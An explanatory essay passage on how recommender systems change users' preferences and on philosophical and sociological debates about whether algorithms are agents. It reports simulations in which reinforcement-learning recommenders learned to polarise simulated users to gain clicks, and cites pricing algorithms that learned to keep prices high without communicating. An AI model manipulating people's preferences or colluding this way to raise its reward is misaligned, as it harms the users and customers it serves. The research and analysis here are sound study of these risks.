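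Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news service, with a small network that learned to predict clicks. In the simulation, seeing an article on a topic raised a user's interest in that topic, and users who liked the top article became more likely to return. With population-based training, the network became accurate sooner, and users' interests changed faster and further. Among equally accurate systems, population-based training went with more change in users' interests when accuracy was above about 60 per cent, and with less change when it was below that level.

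Rotating learners through separate copies of the environment was meant to hide the incentive again by keeping each learner from benefiting from its own earlier influence. This greatly reduced the problem in the simple tests but didn't work well in the simulated news service.

Companies also select among recommenders by testing versions side by side and keeping the one with the best results. Suppose a company tests two next-click rankers on 1,000 users each, all of whom respond like Marta. Version A correctly estimates the chance of a click at 0.5 for calm posts and 0.4 for a first outrage post. Version B wrongly estimates 0.6 for outrage, so it shows outrage on both visits. Version A gets about 1,000 clicks and version B about 1,300, so the company keeps version B because of its mistake.

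The feedback loop makes the mistake hard to detect. Version B's users click on 40 per cent of their first outrage posts and 90 per cent of their second, or 65 per cent overall. If the model doesn't distinguish first posts from later ones, its estimate of 0.6 now looks slightly too low. Without the preference shift, version B would have got only 800 clicks and the company would have kept version A. The company's selection therefore responds to the preference shift, although neither ranker does and nobody at the company needs to know that the shift exists.

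### User tampering

Systems trained directly on long-term reward have a more obvious route to influencing preferences. Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, call this influence user tampering. They say a recommender has an instrumental goal of changing a user's opinions if it can change them and doing so raises its expected reward. Such a system could learn to tamper. They count it as actually exploiting user tampering if, in even one situation, its learned policy makes a different recommendation from the policy that the same learning process would have produced if recommendations had no effect on preferences. The total-clicks ranker went back to calm posts under essentially the same test.

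Kasirzadeh and Evans tested this on five simulated users. A Q-learning system made 30 recommendations to a user, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source, and received a reward for clicks. The "strong left" user, for example, began with a 0.4 chance of clicking on left-wing posts and a 0.1 chance for each of the other kinds. The researchers also added a rule, loosely based on studies of polarisation, that seeing posts from the opposing side makes a user more likely to click on posts from her own side, up to a maximum chance of 0.75.

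This rule can make unpopular recommendations worthwhile. If her preferences didn't change, the strong left user would click on about 12 of 30 left-wing posts. But if she first saw eight right-wing posts, and these were enough to raise her chance of clicking on each left-wing post to 0.75, she would click more in total. The eight would get about 0.8 clicks on average and the 22 left-wing posts after them about 16.5, or 17.3 in all. The speed of polarisation in this example is invented.

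The system learned such a strategy. With left-wing users, it used most of the first quarter of the session to infer what they liked. In the second quarter, it recommended mainly right-wing posts, which they rarely clicked on, and in the second half, mainly left-wing ones. It did the reverse with right-wing users. The centrist's preferences couldn't be polarised, and the system recommended what that user already liked. It followed the same three phases with simulated users it had not been trained on.

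But the gain from tampering was small. A much simpler policy, which recommended the first ten posts at random and then stuck with the most successful source, earned similar rewards. Kasirzadeh and Evans find this worrying because the system repeatedly learned to polarise people even though it could have done about as well without doing so. The result also suggests that a company might be able to prevent tampering without losing many clicks, at least in a setting like this one.

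The simulation shows that a learner can discover and exploit a rule of polarisation when there is one, but not that people follow such a rule, because the researchers built it into the simulation. A real recommender would also have to detect the effect among thousands of kinds of post and distinguish it from the other reasons people's interests change.

The definition of user tampering also covers some harmless influence. Suppose Leah's music service starts her on easy quartets because listeners who begin that way go on to enjoy difficult ones. The service would have made different recommendations if tastes couldn't change, so by this definition it exploits user tampering. A music teacher does much the same, and few people would object.

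One proposed remedy is to reward the recommender for the clicks that a model of the user's original preferences predicts, rather than for her actual clicks. Kasirzadeh and Evans object that such a model goes out of date. If Marta becomes interested in politics through a friend, the feed should be able to adapt. Kenton and colleagues also warn that if engineers build the user model from past clicks, the reward may still depend on preference shifts, because those clicks already reflect how recommendations change people.

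### Measuring a preference shift before deployment

The example of the music teacher raises the question of which preference shifts a company should prevent. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, avoid defining bad shifts. They define some "safe" ones and measure how far a recommender departs from them:

$$D = \sum_t \mathbb{E}\big[\hat r_t(u_t^{\pi}) - \hat r_t(u_t^{\text{safe}})\big]$$

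Here $\hat r_t$ is the value of the item the user chooses at step $t$. The formula calculates this value once using the preferences she developed under the recommender, $u_t^{\pi}$, and once using the preferences she would have had under a safe shift, $u_t^{\text{safe}}$.

The crudest version counts any change from a user's initial preferences as a departure. If value is measured by expected clicks, two outrage posts are worth 1.3 under the preferences Marta develops and 0.4 + 0.4 = 0.8 under her initial ones, so $D$ is 1.3 − 0.8 = 0.5. For two calm posts, $D$ is 0.

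If engineers subtracted $D$ from the total-clicks ranker's reward, two outrage posts would be worth 1.3 − 0.5 = 0.8, less than the 1.0 for two calm posts, so the ranker would go back to showing calm posts. If they subtracted only half of $D$, the outrage posts would be worth 1.05, and the ranker would still choose them.

People's preferences also change for good reasons, so Carroll and colleagues propose a better standard, the "natural shift", which is how preferences would develop if the recommender chose items at random. To estimate shifts before anyone deploys a new recommender, they train a model on records of what people saw and chose, and use it to simulate how their preferences would develop.

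In tests on simulated users, a recommender trained by reinforcement learning drove users' preferences towards one spot. A short-sighted recommender, which considered only immediate engagement, did the same to a lesser degree. On the study's measure, the reinforcement learner scored 35 per cent worse than the short-sighted recommender, which scored 40 per cent worse than one penalised for causing shifts. A recommender can therefore change people considerably without having any goal of changing them.

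The natural shift is a debatable standard, since a random feed also influences people. The method would also flag a recommender that changed Marta's mind by showing her unusually good arguments. Carroll and colleagues accept that their approach will penalise some harmless systems, because no list of safe shifts is likely to be complete.

### Recommenders in use

The results on hidden incentives, user tampering and induced preference shifts all come from simulations whose designers made preferences changeable. How much they apply to real platforms depends partly on whether those platforms train for long-term reward. Carroll and colleagues described this in 2022 as a growing trend, with notable work by YouTube and Meta. Kasirzadeh and Evans wrote that Facebook had begun to use reinforcement learning. But Carroll and colleagues wrote that the extent of manipulative influence on preferences in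 practice "has yet to be measured".

Lazar and colleagues (2025) describe today's feeds as reinforcement learners, but that doesn't fit the model in X's 2026 documentation. Neither description is enough to tell whether a system pursues changes in users' preferences. A reinforcement learner may discount later rewards so heavily that it behaves like the next-click ranker. Conversely, X's engineers could add a long-term goal by hand, for example by raising the weight on replies because test users with a higher weight kept coming back for months.

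Field experiments can't settle whether a recommender pursues goals either. Users changed after researchers turned on X's ranking, which shows that the ranking influenced them, but a ranker that optimizes only for the next click could have had the same effect.

For a more direct test, a platform could build a model of its users from its logs, as Carroll and colleagues propose, and make a second version in which preferences never change. It could then train the same recommender on each and count how often the recommendations differ. A consistent difference would be evidence that the training exploits preference shifts, provided that the user model accurately represents how recommendations change people. That is difficult to check because the logs record what people clicked on, not why their tastes changed.

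## Whether agency requires intention, understanding or interests of one's own

The total-clicks ranker learned to show outrage because of what outrage led Marta to do next, but many philosophers would still deny that it acted. For them, acting takes a mind. The argument against machine agency goes as follows:

1. To act is to do something intentionally, which means doing it for a reason.
2. Doing something for a reason requires beliefs, desires and some understanding of what one is doing.
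3. Recommenders have no beliefs, desires or understanding.
4. Recommenders therefore don't act.

The first two premises owe most to Elizabeth Anscombe and Donald Davidson. Anscombe's *Intention* (1957) identifies intentional actions as those to which the question "Why?" applies, in the sense that asks for a person's reason. Suppose Marta is asked why she reported a post on X. If she explains that it was a scam, she reported it intentionally. If she says she didn't know she had reported anything, the question doesn't apply, so the report wasn't intentional. Davidson argued in 1963 that such a reason consists of a desire, or a similar attitude, and a belief. Marta wants fewer scams on X and believes that reporting them helps. The desire and belief must also *cause* her to report the post. If she has both but hits the button by accident, they don't explain the report.

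An action can still have effects that nobody intended. Davidson, who devised the example of the light and the prowler, held that alerting the prowler is the woman's action because the same movement was intentional under another description, "switching on the light". A recommender could therefore start quarrels without intending to and still be acting, but only if what it did was intentional under some description. X's feed put the parking complaint above the dog photo because the complaint had the higher score, which explains the order without giving any reason that the software had.

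### Agents without intentions

The first premise seems to exclude some animals. A spider that mends its web seems to be doing something, but it is doubtful that it has a reason in Davidson's sense. Pacherie (2026), in *Agency*, observes that philosophers have mostly modelled agency on human intentional action, and that this makes it difficult to say anything positive about simpler kinds. Kelley (2026), in *The Normative Function of Intentional Action*, argues that we need the concept of intentional action to focus our evaluations. This would help to explain the Knobe effect, people's tendency to call a harmful side effect intentional more readily than a helpful one. If Kelley is right, "intentional" may pick out the things agents do that most need evaluating, which leaves room for agents to do things that are not intentional.

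*On the Morality of Artificial Agents* (2004), by Luciano Floridi and J. W. Sanders, defines agency by three criteria, without any mental requirements. An agent is *interactive* if it responds to a stimulus by changing state, *autonomous* if it can change state without a stimulus, and *adaptable* if it can change the rules by which its state changes. Whether a system meets these criteria depends on the chosen level of abstraction, meaning the set of features someone uses to describe it.

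Whether X's feed meets the three criteria depends on the level at which it is observed. Marta sees only posts and her own taps. When she likes a quarrelsome post, the feed changes, and new posts also arrive while she does nothing. After a few months, liking the same kind of post may bring her different posts than it used to, so at her level the feed meets all three criteria. An engineer can also see the stored histories and the model's parameters. At that level, the rule that turns histories into scores stays the same until someone retrains the model, so the system isn't adaptable unless the engineer counts retraining as part of it.

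*Ethics of Designing Artificial Agents* replies to Floridi and Sanders using this difference between the user's view and the designer's view. It supposes that a table controls each artificial agent, and separates agents that can modify their own table from those that can't. The paper argues that, at the designer's level, an agent that can't modify its table differs from a human agent and isn't a moral agent. A ranking model between retrainings corresponds to an agent of this kind.

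The more common objection is that the criteria admit too much. A modern thermostat can respond to cold, switch the heating on by a timer and learn when the household gets up, so it is interactive, autonomous and adaptable. Floridi and Sanders accept a wider class of agents as the main drawback of their approach. The drawback is more serious than it first appears because they extend the criteria to *moral* agents. They call an agent morally good if all its actions respect some threshold, and evil if any action violates it. If the threshold for a baby's bedroom is 12 degrees, a thermostat that lets the room fall to 11 degrees one night is evil by this definition, although most people would call it faulty.

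Using "agent" this broadly is much less of a problem if the word carries no moral meaning, since computer scientists already use it about as broadly. But then the criteria don't refute the first premise. A follower of Davidson can accept that X's feed is interactive, autonomous and adaptable, and still deny that it acts for reasons.

### Whether a feed wants clicks

Daniel Dennett's work gives a reason to doubt the third premise. He distinguished three ways to predict what a system will do. From the *physical stance*, one applies the laws of physics to it. From the *design stance*, one assumes that it will work as its makers designed it. From the *intentional stance*, one treats it as a rational holder of beliefs and desires and predicts that it will do whatever would satisfy the desires if the beliefs were true. Few people can follow a chess program's calculations, but anyone who knows chess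 can predict that it will move a threatened queen. Dennett held that if the intentional stance predicts a system's behavior reliably and in detail, the system really has beliefs and desires, and there is no further inner fact about whether it does.

Someone could say that a thermostat believes the room is too cold and wants it warmer. This correctly predicts that the heating will come on, but so does the rule "it switches on below 19 degrees". Dennett was willing to count the thermostat as a very simple believer, and saw no sharp line between it and us. Dung's *Understanding Artificial Agency* follows Dennett on this minimal kind of goal, but stresses that attributing the goal must help to predict, understand or control the system. A pocket calculator fails this test, because "it wants to get sums right" adds nothing to "it does sums".

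We can test "it wants clicks" against "it sorts posts by their predicted chance of a click" in the same way, using the next-click ranker. Over two visits, outrage posts would get more clicks from Marta than calm ones, so someone who knows this and thinks the ranker wants clicks should expect it to show outrage posts. It shows calm posts, as someone would expect from the description of its sorting rule.

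A faulty estimate causes a similar failure. In the gardening example, the model underestimated how often Marta would like gardening posts. Someone who assumes that "it wants likes" would expect her feed to show gardening posts, but it shows cooking posts.

A defender of the intentional stance can repair both predictions by saying that the next-click ranker wants a click *now*, and that the other feed wants likes but has a false belief about gardening. These repairs work, but each restates a fact about the scoring rule or its estimates as a desire or a belief. For a feed like X's, the intentional stance is therefore a rough substitute for a short description of the design. It may still be useful to Marta, who can't see the feed's predictions and has to guess them from her own habits.

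For other systems, attributing a goal helps more with prediction. In Kasirzadeh and Evans's simulation, nobody programmed the recommender to polarise users, but someone who knew that it pursued total clicks, and how users responded, could have predicted that it might. Attributing a goal helps even more with a language-model agent. Suppose one is assigned to collect gardening news for Marta, and its usual source goes offline. Someone who assumes that it wants gardening news can predict that it will look for another source, whereas a description of its neural network would hardly help them predict this.

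Davidson's followers can reply that describing a system as having beliefs and desires may be useful even if no beliefs or desires cause its behaviour. They require such causes, whereas Dennett requires only a pattern in the behaviour that the intentional stance captures. Dung takes a middle position, arguing that such patterns are enough for minimal goals but not for acting for reasons.

### Esposito on communication without thought

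Understanding is also part of the second premise. The sociologist Elena Esposito accepts that algorithms don't think or understand, but argues that they can still take part in communication. She prefers the term "artificial communication" to "artificial intelligence".

Her view builds on the theory of Niklas Luhmann, in which communication happens when someone takes an utterance as conveying information, whatever the other party was thinking. It doesn't require a thought to move from one head to another. Suppose Leah's music service recommends a cellist she has never heard of. Nobody at the company chose this cellist for her, and the software has no opinion of the cellist. Leah still learns something, and her response influences what the service recommends next. The service can surprise her with something relevant because it uses the choices of many other listeners, who weren't trying to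 tell her anything.

This distinguishes the recommender from a book. A reader can usually trace what she learns from a book to something its author meant, but no author meant Leah to hear about this cellist. It also helps explain why people can have long and useful conversations with a chatbot without first settling whether the chatbot has a mind.

But Esposito's account doesn't refute the argument from intention, because taking part in communication may require less than acting. In Luhmann's theory, communication depends largely on the receiver. Leah has to treat the recommendation as information, but her doing so doesn't give the service a reason for making it. Esposito does show that a system can have a place in social life without understanding anything, so a sociologist can study that place without first proving that the system is an agent.

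### Norms of one's own

Some philosophers of biology think that intention is the wrong test for agency. A bacterium has no beliefs, yet it swims towards food and dies if it finds none. In *Defining Agency*, Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde take cases like this as their model and set three conditions. An agent must be an individual that distinguishes itself from its surroundings, be an active source of its interactions with them, and regulate those interactions by norms of its own.

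A bacterium meets all three conditions, and their other examples show why they require all three. A gas isn't an individual, because only its container holds it together. A kitten warmed by its mother is an individual and needs the warmth, but the mother is the source of the activity. A person with Parkinson's disease is the source of her tremors, but the tremors don't serve any norm of hers.

Something can be the source of an activity without supplying the energy for it. A gliding bird lets the wind carry it and steers with small movements. A diver and someone who has fallen off a cliff are in nearly the same physical situation once they are in the air, but the diver brought it about by jumping. This helps the case for counting recommenders as agents, because although Marta does all the clicking, the feed repeatedly changes what she can click on.

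Individuality is harder to establish. Barandiaran and colleagues define an individual as a network of processes that keep each other going, each of which would run down without the others. A cell's chemical reactions build its membrane, and the membrane keeps the reactions together. X's ranking model doesn't maintain the servers it runs on, and whether the spam filter counts as part of "the recommender" depends on how engineers choose to divide the software. Ranking helps bring in the money that pays for the electricity, but that loop runs through advertisers, users and staff, so the company is a better candidate for a self-maintaining individual than the ranking model is.

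The condition about norms raises the question of whether a company's click target could become the system's own norm. Barandiaran and colleagues deny that a norm belongs to a system merely because an observer or designer judges the system by it, but they allow that norms can come from outside. People get many of their norms from society, and these become their own when they internalise them, act on them, and succeed or fail by them. Failure should also affect the person in some way.

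Leah's wish to stay near her brother is her own even if her parents taught her to look after him. People's habitus is also their own, though they acquire it from their social surroundings. So if a system's click target doesn't count as an interest of its own, the reason can't be that the target came from outside the system.

A reinforcement learning recommender seems to meet part of this standard. Training builds the target into its parameters, its choices can succeed or fail, and failure changes the parameters. But it doesn't need to succeed to keep running. A recommender that gets no clicks runs as well as one that gets millions, until somebody at the company switches it off. By contrast, if Leah neglected her brother, she would damage a relationship that is part of her life.

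She can also weigh this goal against others and decide that her parents expected too much of her. A recommender has no comparable ability. If X changed its reply weight from 5 to −5, the software would demote quarrels as readily as it had promoted them. A Q-learning system might keep acting on the old target for a while because its stored estimates would take time to change, but this delay would not be an attempt to preserve the old target.

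A company could delete any recommender that fell below a certain number of clicks and copy the successful ones. A recommender's existence would then depend on its clicks, and the survivors would tend to be good at getting them. Breeders select dogs in a similar way, and dogs are agents. But a dog keeps itself alive between the breeder's decisions by eating, healing and staying warm, while the company would do all the work of maintaining the recommenders as well as selecting them.

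Barandiaran and colleagues don't limit the biological standard for agency to bodily survival. Their self-maintaining networks include metabolism, but also habits, patterns of brain activity and social practices that sustain each other. A woman who dies saving a stranger can therefore meet the standard, because she may preserve the kind of life she stands for at the cost of her body. Barandiaran and colleagues regard life as sufficient for agency but not necessary, so software could qualify in principle. It would need an organisation that its own activity sustained, and a click target doesn't provide one.

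*Emergence and Autonomous Agency* (Barandiaran, 2025) extends this approach from protocells to human beings, whose purposes also involve intentions and reasons. On this view, intentional action is a late and complicated form of agency, and Davidson was wrong to start his account with it.

### Degrees and dimensions

Some researchers treat agency as a matter of degree, because a single yes-or-no verdict would put a spam filter in the same category as a system that can run errands online. In *Agency in Humans and AI*, Chai and Railton (2026) contrast passive AI systems with those that have "some degree of agency".

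Chan, Salganik and colleagues (2023), in *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems*, list four characteristics that tend to increase a system's agency, especially in combination:

- **Underspecification:** the system can reach a goal without instructions on how to reach it.
- **Directness of impact:** its actions affect the world without a human stepping in.
- **Goal-directedness:** it behaves as if someone had designed or trained it to achieve a measurable objective.
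- **Long-term planning:** its decisions depend on each other over time, or it makes predictions about the distant future.

Chan and colleagues give the example of a literature review. A person using a search engine has to think of queries, choose papers, read them and write the summary, whereas a more agentic system needs only the topic. Many factory robots run for long periods without an operator, but Chan and colleagues don't regard them as agents, because the robots work within strict limits and affect only the product.

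Dung describes agency along five dimensions: goal-directedness, autonomy, efficacy (affecting the world without help), planning and intentionality. The other four require at least minimal goal-directedness. A robot that moves at random may start by itself and knock things over, but without a goal it isn't an agent. Dung reserves intentionality for systems that have beliefs and can reflect on their reasons and endorse or revise them. Dung thus keeps the demanding philosophical idea of action, but as one dimension among five.

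Dung distinguishes two levels of goal-directedness: habitual control and, above it, goal-directed control. A system under habitual control stores the value of each action, while one under goal-directed control separately represents what each action leads to and how valuable that outcome is, then uses both to work out the best action. Psychologists test animals for goal-directed control by making a reward worthless and checking whether the animal immediately stops working for it.

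The same test can be applied to recommenders by supposing that the company decides clicks on outrage posts are now worth nothing. The Q-learning system has stored a high value for opening with outrage and keeps opening with it until new rewards have lowered that value, which makes its control habitual. X's scoring rule keeps the predicted reactions separate from the weights, so a cut in the reply weight can reorder the feed at the next request. The supervised ranker, together with its weights, is therefore closer to goal-directed control than the Q-learning system, although only the Q-learning system is an agent on Butlin's account.

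A newer proposal again defines agency by a single property. In *Agency as a functional kind* (*Mind & Language*), Davoody Beni (2026) identifies the essence of agency as the ability to make counterfactual models of the outcomes of one's actions. The definition is deliberately broad enough to include artificial agents.

X's ranking model can model the outcomes of its own actions only on a loose reading. It might score a thousand posts for Marta when the app has room for ten, and the other 990 scores estimate how she would react to posts she won't see. But the scores don't estimate what showing her a post would change. Suppose Marta has a 0.30 chance of replying to a friend's post if the feed shows it, and a 0.25 chance if it doesn't, because she often visits his page anyway. She has a 0.10 chance of replying to a stranger's post if the feed shows it, and would otherwise never find it. A ranker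 that predicts replies puts the friend first. A system that modelled the outcomes of its own actions would estimate that showing the friend's post adds only 0.05 expected replies, while showing the stranger's adds 0.10.

On this stricter reading, neither the supervised ranker nor the Q-learning system is an agent. The Q-learning system fails because it stores the values of actions without modelling what they lead to. Reinforcement learning systems that do build such a model would qualify.

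Walden (2018), in *Nature, agency, and the nature of agency*, doubts that anyone could settle on a single definition of agency. He compares it to art, whose nature is essentially contested. If he is right, the search for one essential property may fail even though some uses of "agent" are better than others.

### Three systems compared

The table applies Dung's dimensions, underspecification from Chan and colleagues, and the stricter reading of Davoody Beni's criterion to three systems. The first is a supervised ranker with hand-set weights, like X's. The second is a Q-learning recommender that keeps learning from total clicks. The third is a language-model agent that can browse the web, send messages and run other software for Marta.

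| | Supervised ranker | Q-learning recommender | Language-model agent with tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Goal-directedness** | Weighs outcomes by their value, but only one step ahead | Works towards total clicks, by habit | Often finds another route to a goal when one fails |
| **Underspecification** | Low: people choose the reactions and their weights | Medium: people choose the reward, and it finds the sequence of posts | High: one sentence can set the task |
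| **Autonomy** | Low: waits for a request and learns only when engineers retrain it | Medium: waits for a visit, but keeps learning | Medium: waits for a task, then takes many steps alone |
| **Efficacy** | Low: controls only the order of posts | Low: controls only the choice of posts | Medium or high, depending on its tools and permissions |
| **Planning** | None | Some: learns that one post can prepare for another | Some or much, depending on the model |
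| **Counterfactual models of its actions** | No | No | Plausibly |
| **Intentionality** | None | None | Disputed |

The entries on efficacy depend on how one views Marta's role. X's software orders her feed without anyone approving the result, so it directly affects what she sees. But Dung denies even minimal efficacy to a system that only presents information for a person to act on, and a quarrel starts only if Marta replies, whereas the language-model agent can send the reply itself.

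Dung considers one system more of an agent than another overall only if it scores at least as high on every dimension and higher on at least one. By that rule, the language-model agent is more of an agent than either recommender. Neither recommender is more of an agent than the other overall, because the supervised ranker is better at weighing outcomes and the Q-learning system is better at planning.

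Dung rated language models without tools much lower, judging that they lacked even minimal autonomy and efficacy because they only produce text and ChatGPT does nothing until someone prompts it. Adding tools and a long task changes both ratings, even if the underlying model is the same.

Intentionality is the hardest criterion to assess. A language-model agent can state reasons for a step, criticise them and choose differently. This looks like the reflection that Dung requires, but the stated reasons might not control the choice. Contreras found that chatbots' descriptions of themselves hardly matched how people rated their behaviour. An experimenter could test whether a stated reason controls the choice in a particular case by changing the fact the agent cites. If the agent says it chose a supplier because of the price, it should choose differently when the price goes up.

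Shea (2026), in *Representation and Agency*, adds a dimension he thinks accounts of AI agency have largely overlooked: the consistency of a system's representations and the unity of its purposes. A person who books a holiday and then accepts a job that starts the same week will normally notice the clash and give something up. A language-model agent could score highly on every row of the table during one task and pursue an incompatible aim in the next, which studies of single tasks would miss.

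The argument from intention is therefore much stronger for some machines than for others. Predictions and weights explain the supervised ranker's outputs at least as well as beliefs and desires would, so the third premise is secure for the ranker, and anyone who accepts the first two premises should conclude that it doesn't act. For a language-model agent, the third premise needs evidence about what produces the agent's choices.

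### Consciousness and moral status

None of these verdicts settles whether a system is conscious. Dung defines all five dimensions without mentioning experience, so a system could in principle get the top score on each and still feel nothing. Whether that is possible in practice is an empirical question. Chan and colleagues also set consciousness aside.

Moral status, which a being has if it matters morally for its own sake, is also a separate question. On the dominant view, it depends on sentience, the capacity for pleasant and unpleasant experiences. Some philosophers think a form of agency could be enough without sentience, perhaps the ability to reflect on and endorse one's interests. Dung takes no side but points out that minimal goals alone don't make a system's interests matter morally. A low score for agency doesn't rule out moral status either. It is wrong to hurt a newborn baby,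 even though she can't make plans or reflect on her reasons.

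## Whether the agent is the model, the company or the whole network

Every Monday, Leah's music service gives her a playlist of 30 songs. If the service picked songs at random, about 9 of them would be shorter than three minutes, but on a typical Monday 18 are. The recommender ranks songs by the predicted chance that she will play them to the end, a target the company chose, and people finish short songs more often. The model learns from which songs listeners skip and which they finish, and some musicians have responded by cutting their long introductions.

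If something here acts, in one of the senses that don't require reasons or understanding, the agent could be any of at least four things that sociologists and philosophers have proposed: the network of people and things around the playlist, the trained model, the platform together with its users, or the company.

### Hotel keys and "hundreds of hands"

Actor-network theory, which Bruno Latour, Michel Callon and John Law developed in the 1980s, describes people and things in the same terms. It uses the word *actant* for anything, human or not, that affects the course of events.

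In *Technology Is Society Made Durable* (1991), Latour describes a hotel manager whose guests keep walking off with their room keys. He asks them to leave the keys at the desk and puts up a notice, but many still forget. He then attaches a heavy metal weight to each key, and guests hand the keys in to get the weight out of their pockets, whatever they think of his request. The weight has no intentions and would achieve nothing without the manager, the guests and the keys, but the manager needs it to get guests to return their keys.

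The skip button on Leah's phone plays a similar part. Someone bored by a long introduction on a record player has to get up and move the needle, so she may well sit through it. On a phone she can skip the song with one tap, which the app logs. In Latour's terms, the button is an actant that contributes to the playlist's tendency to favour short songs, along with the model, the engineers and the musicians.

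Airoldi calls this the *networked view* of machine learning. He quotes the anthropologist Nick Seaver, who describes algorithmic systems as networks with "hundreds of hands" reaching into them to adjust settings and swap parts. At Leah's service, an engineer might change how much a song's popularity counts, listen to the result and ask her colleagues to listen too. A product manager might then try the new setting on a few thousand listeners and withdraw it if they listen less. All these decisions, made by people who have never heard of Leah, affect her playlist.

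Malte Ziewitz uses "algorithmic drama" for the popular story in which algorithms are mysterious and powerful actors. Daniel Neyland argues that an algorithm can't hold power by itself, and that its apparent agency lies in a wider set of associations. *Democratic Algorithms* (2024) accepts that algorithms have become deeply embedded in democratic institutions, but it studies what a democratic institution does rather than the usual question of what algorithms do to democracy.

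The networked view is right that the model depends on engineers and phones to produce the playlist, but this isn't enough to show that the model isn't an agent. People depend on other people and things too. Leah couldn't have applied to college without a teacher, a form and a deadline, and she was still an agent when she applied.

The theory also counts a great many things as actants, and it is hard to say where to stop. A post on The Society Pages discusses an article in which Sayes, a defender of the theory, concedes that its proponents have been reluctant to define "nonhuman" precisely. Francis Lee uses the theory differently, treating agency as a verb, "agencing", for how people negotiate who or what gets room to act. When a musician complains about the playlist, the company's press office may reply that "the algorithm" chose the songs, while its engineers tell investors that they built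 the playlist themselves. Lee would examine how each description comes to be accepted, without deciding which is more accurate.

### The dispute over symmetry

In *Epistemological Chicken* (1992), Harry Collins and Steven Yearley attacked the equal treatment of people and things. One of their targets was Callon's study of an attempt to farm scallops in the French bay of Saint-Brieuc. The project depended on scallop larvae anchoring themselves to collectors, and Callon described the larvae, the fishermen and the researchers alike as parties whose cooperation had to be won.

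Collins and Yearley asked how a sociologist could know what the larvae did. He could repeat what marine biologists told him, but that would restore the expert authority that sociologists of science had set out to examine. Or he could give his own account of the larvae, but he had no training for that. Collins and Yearley also complained that the new vocabulary changed little in the story.

Callon and Latour replied to Collins and Yearley in *Don't Throw the Baby Out with the Bath School!* (1992), denying that they attributed human intentions to things. They thought their critics assumed that every explanation must appeal either to nature or to society. Callon and Latour wanted to study how people come to draw the line between the two, so they refused to decide beforehand who or what acts and followed the disputes in which scientists and engineers settle that question.

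Collins and Yearley's objection applies to a sociologist who writes that the model favours short songs because an engineer told her so. Unlike Callon, though, she can avoid relying on the engineer's word by auditing the service with test accounts, which requires some technical skill. Callon and Latour's reply is sensible advice for studying an argument inside the company about why short songs are favoured, but it doesn't help to decide who is right, and an experiment might. Symmetry is therefore best taken as a rule for beginning an inquiry, and is much less convincing as a finding that the skip button and the product manager act in the same way.

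### Trading algorithms that respond to each other

In The Conversation's *Financial trading bots have fascinating similarities to people*, the sociologist Christian Borch argues that the networked view misses how trading algorithms interact with one another. He accepts that people program these algorithms and that the algorithms can't think or feel. But once they are running in a market, they buy and sell without human intervention and respond to one another. One algorithm may place many buy orders to make a rival predict a price rise, then cancel them. Programmers also disguise their algorithms' orders so that rivals can't detect a pattern and predict the next order. Sociologists have long thought that such mutual anticipation is central to social life.

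Airoldi quotes Borch's claim that machine learning systems in some domains have "true independent agency". He also quotes Borch's objection that actor-network theory can't account for what algorithms do among themselves, because it focuses on how human agency is bound up with things. *Trading Beyond Understanding* (2026), the University of Copenhagen's announcement of Borch's book on machine learning in markets, uses the weaker phrase "semi-independent". The book draws on more than 200 interviews.

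Borch's most dramatic example is the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, which no trader or programmer had planned. In about four and a half minutes, trading algorithms reacting to each other made American markets fall sharply, with losses of around a trillion dollars before trading stopped.

The crash is good evidence that people's intentions don't explain everything algorithms do, but weaker evidence that a single algorithm is an agent. Programmers told Borch that their algorithms get carried away once they interact, as people do in a mob, which suggests studying the crowd of algorithms. Pricing software is a similar case, because one algorithm can't keep prices high if its rivals undercut it. *Human-machine social systems* (Tsvetkova, Yasseri and colleagues, 2024) reports simulations in which Q-learning algorithms learned to keep prices above the competitive level without communicating.

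People also remain closely involved in high-frequency trading. *Cultures of high-frequency trading* counts algorithms among the interacting agents in markets but calls such trading "first and foremost a cultural phenomenon", in which people and algorithms each have their own ways of turning information into practice.

Leah's playlist also reaches her without human approval, but that isn't enough for agency, since a music box plays unsupervised too. Borch's argument depends on mutual adjustment, and the ranking model doesn't adjust to any rival, though another part of the service might. Suppose fraudsters run bots that play a song to the end thousands of times to push it up the playlist. The service trains a detector to discount plays from accounts that never skip anything, the bots' software learns to skip now and then, and the detector adapts in turn. Someone who studied only the engineers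 would miss much of this contest.

Airoldi groups Borch with Esposito and with his own work on machine habitus under a *cultural view*, in which patterns learned from human data make a system's agency possible. He points out that a hotel key's weight stays the same whatever the guests do, while a recommender changes its predictions in response to its users. He also warns that the cultural view can lead to mild anthropomorphism and make it harder to trace who is accountable, whereas researchers who take the networked view look for the engineers and the poorly paid people who label data.

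He concludes that the two views are complementary because they help with different research problems. This is true of them as research programmes, since one sociologist can spend a year with the playlist's engineers while another studies how the model's categories of music change with its listeners, and each will learn things the other can't. But Neyland and Borch also make claims about where agency lies, and an algorithm's agency can't be both only apparent and truly independent unless "agency" means two different things.

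### Listeners as parts of a machine

*On Social Machines for Algorithmic Regulation* (Cristianini and Scantamburlo, 2019) proposes a larger unit, the social machine, defined as a machine in which people, called participants, do some of the work. One example is a factory assembly line, where it doesn't matter who performs each operation as long as it happens in the same way and at the same time.

Designers can instruct and pay the participants, as a factory does, or they can set up the system so that people do the machine's work as a by-product of pursuing their own ends. In the ESP game, two players who couldn't communicate saw the same picture and scored by typing the same word. They played for fun, and the words they agreed on became labels for the picture. The game's inventors calculated that 5,000 players could label more than 400 million images in a month.

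Leah's playlist works in the second way. She finishes songs because she likes them, and the model uses this to learn what to recommend to other people. Cristianini and Scantamburlo call a social machine *autonomous* if the whole pursues a goal and no participant determines how it behaves, as with the recommenders of YouTube and Amazon. A typical assembly line doesn't qualify, because it can't respond to a change in its surroundings without new instructions. Wikipedia is a partial case, since its editors keep debating and revising the rules that govern them.

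This account helps with a puzzle that *Who is the algorithm?* (Savolainen, 2023) starts from. Critics describe algorithms as an outside force that manipulates users, while others describe them as a mirror of what users do. Savolainen argues that users and platforms shape each other, but on unequal terms, because users have little control over how their behaviour becomes data or what the system uses it for. If Leah stops a song because her bus has arrived, the service may record it as a song she didn't want to finish. The playlist reflects its listeners only in the respects that the company measures.

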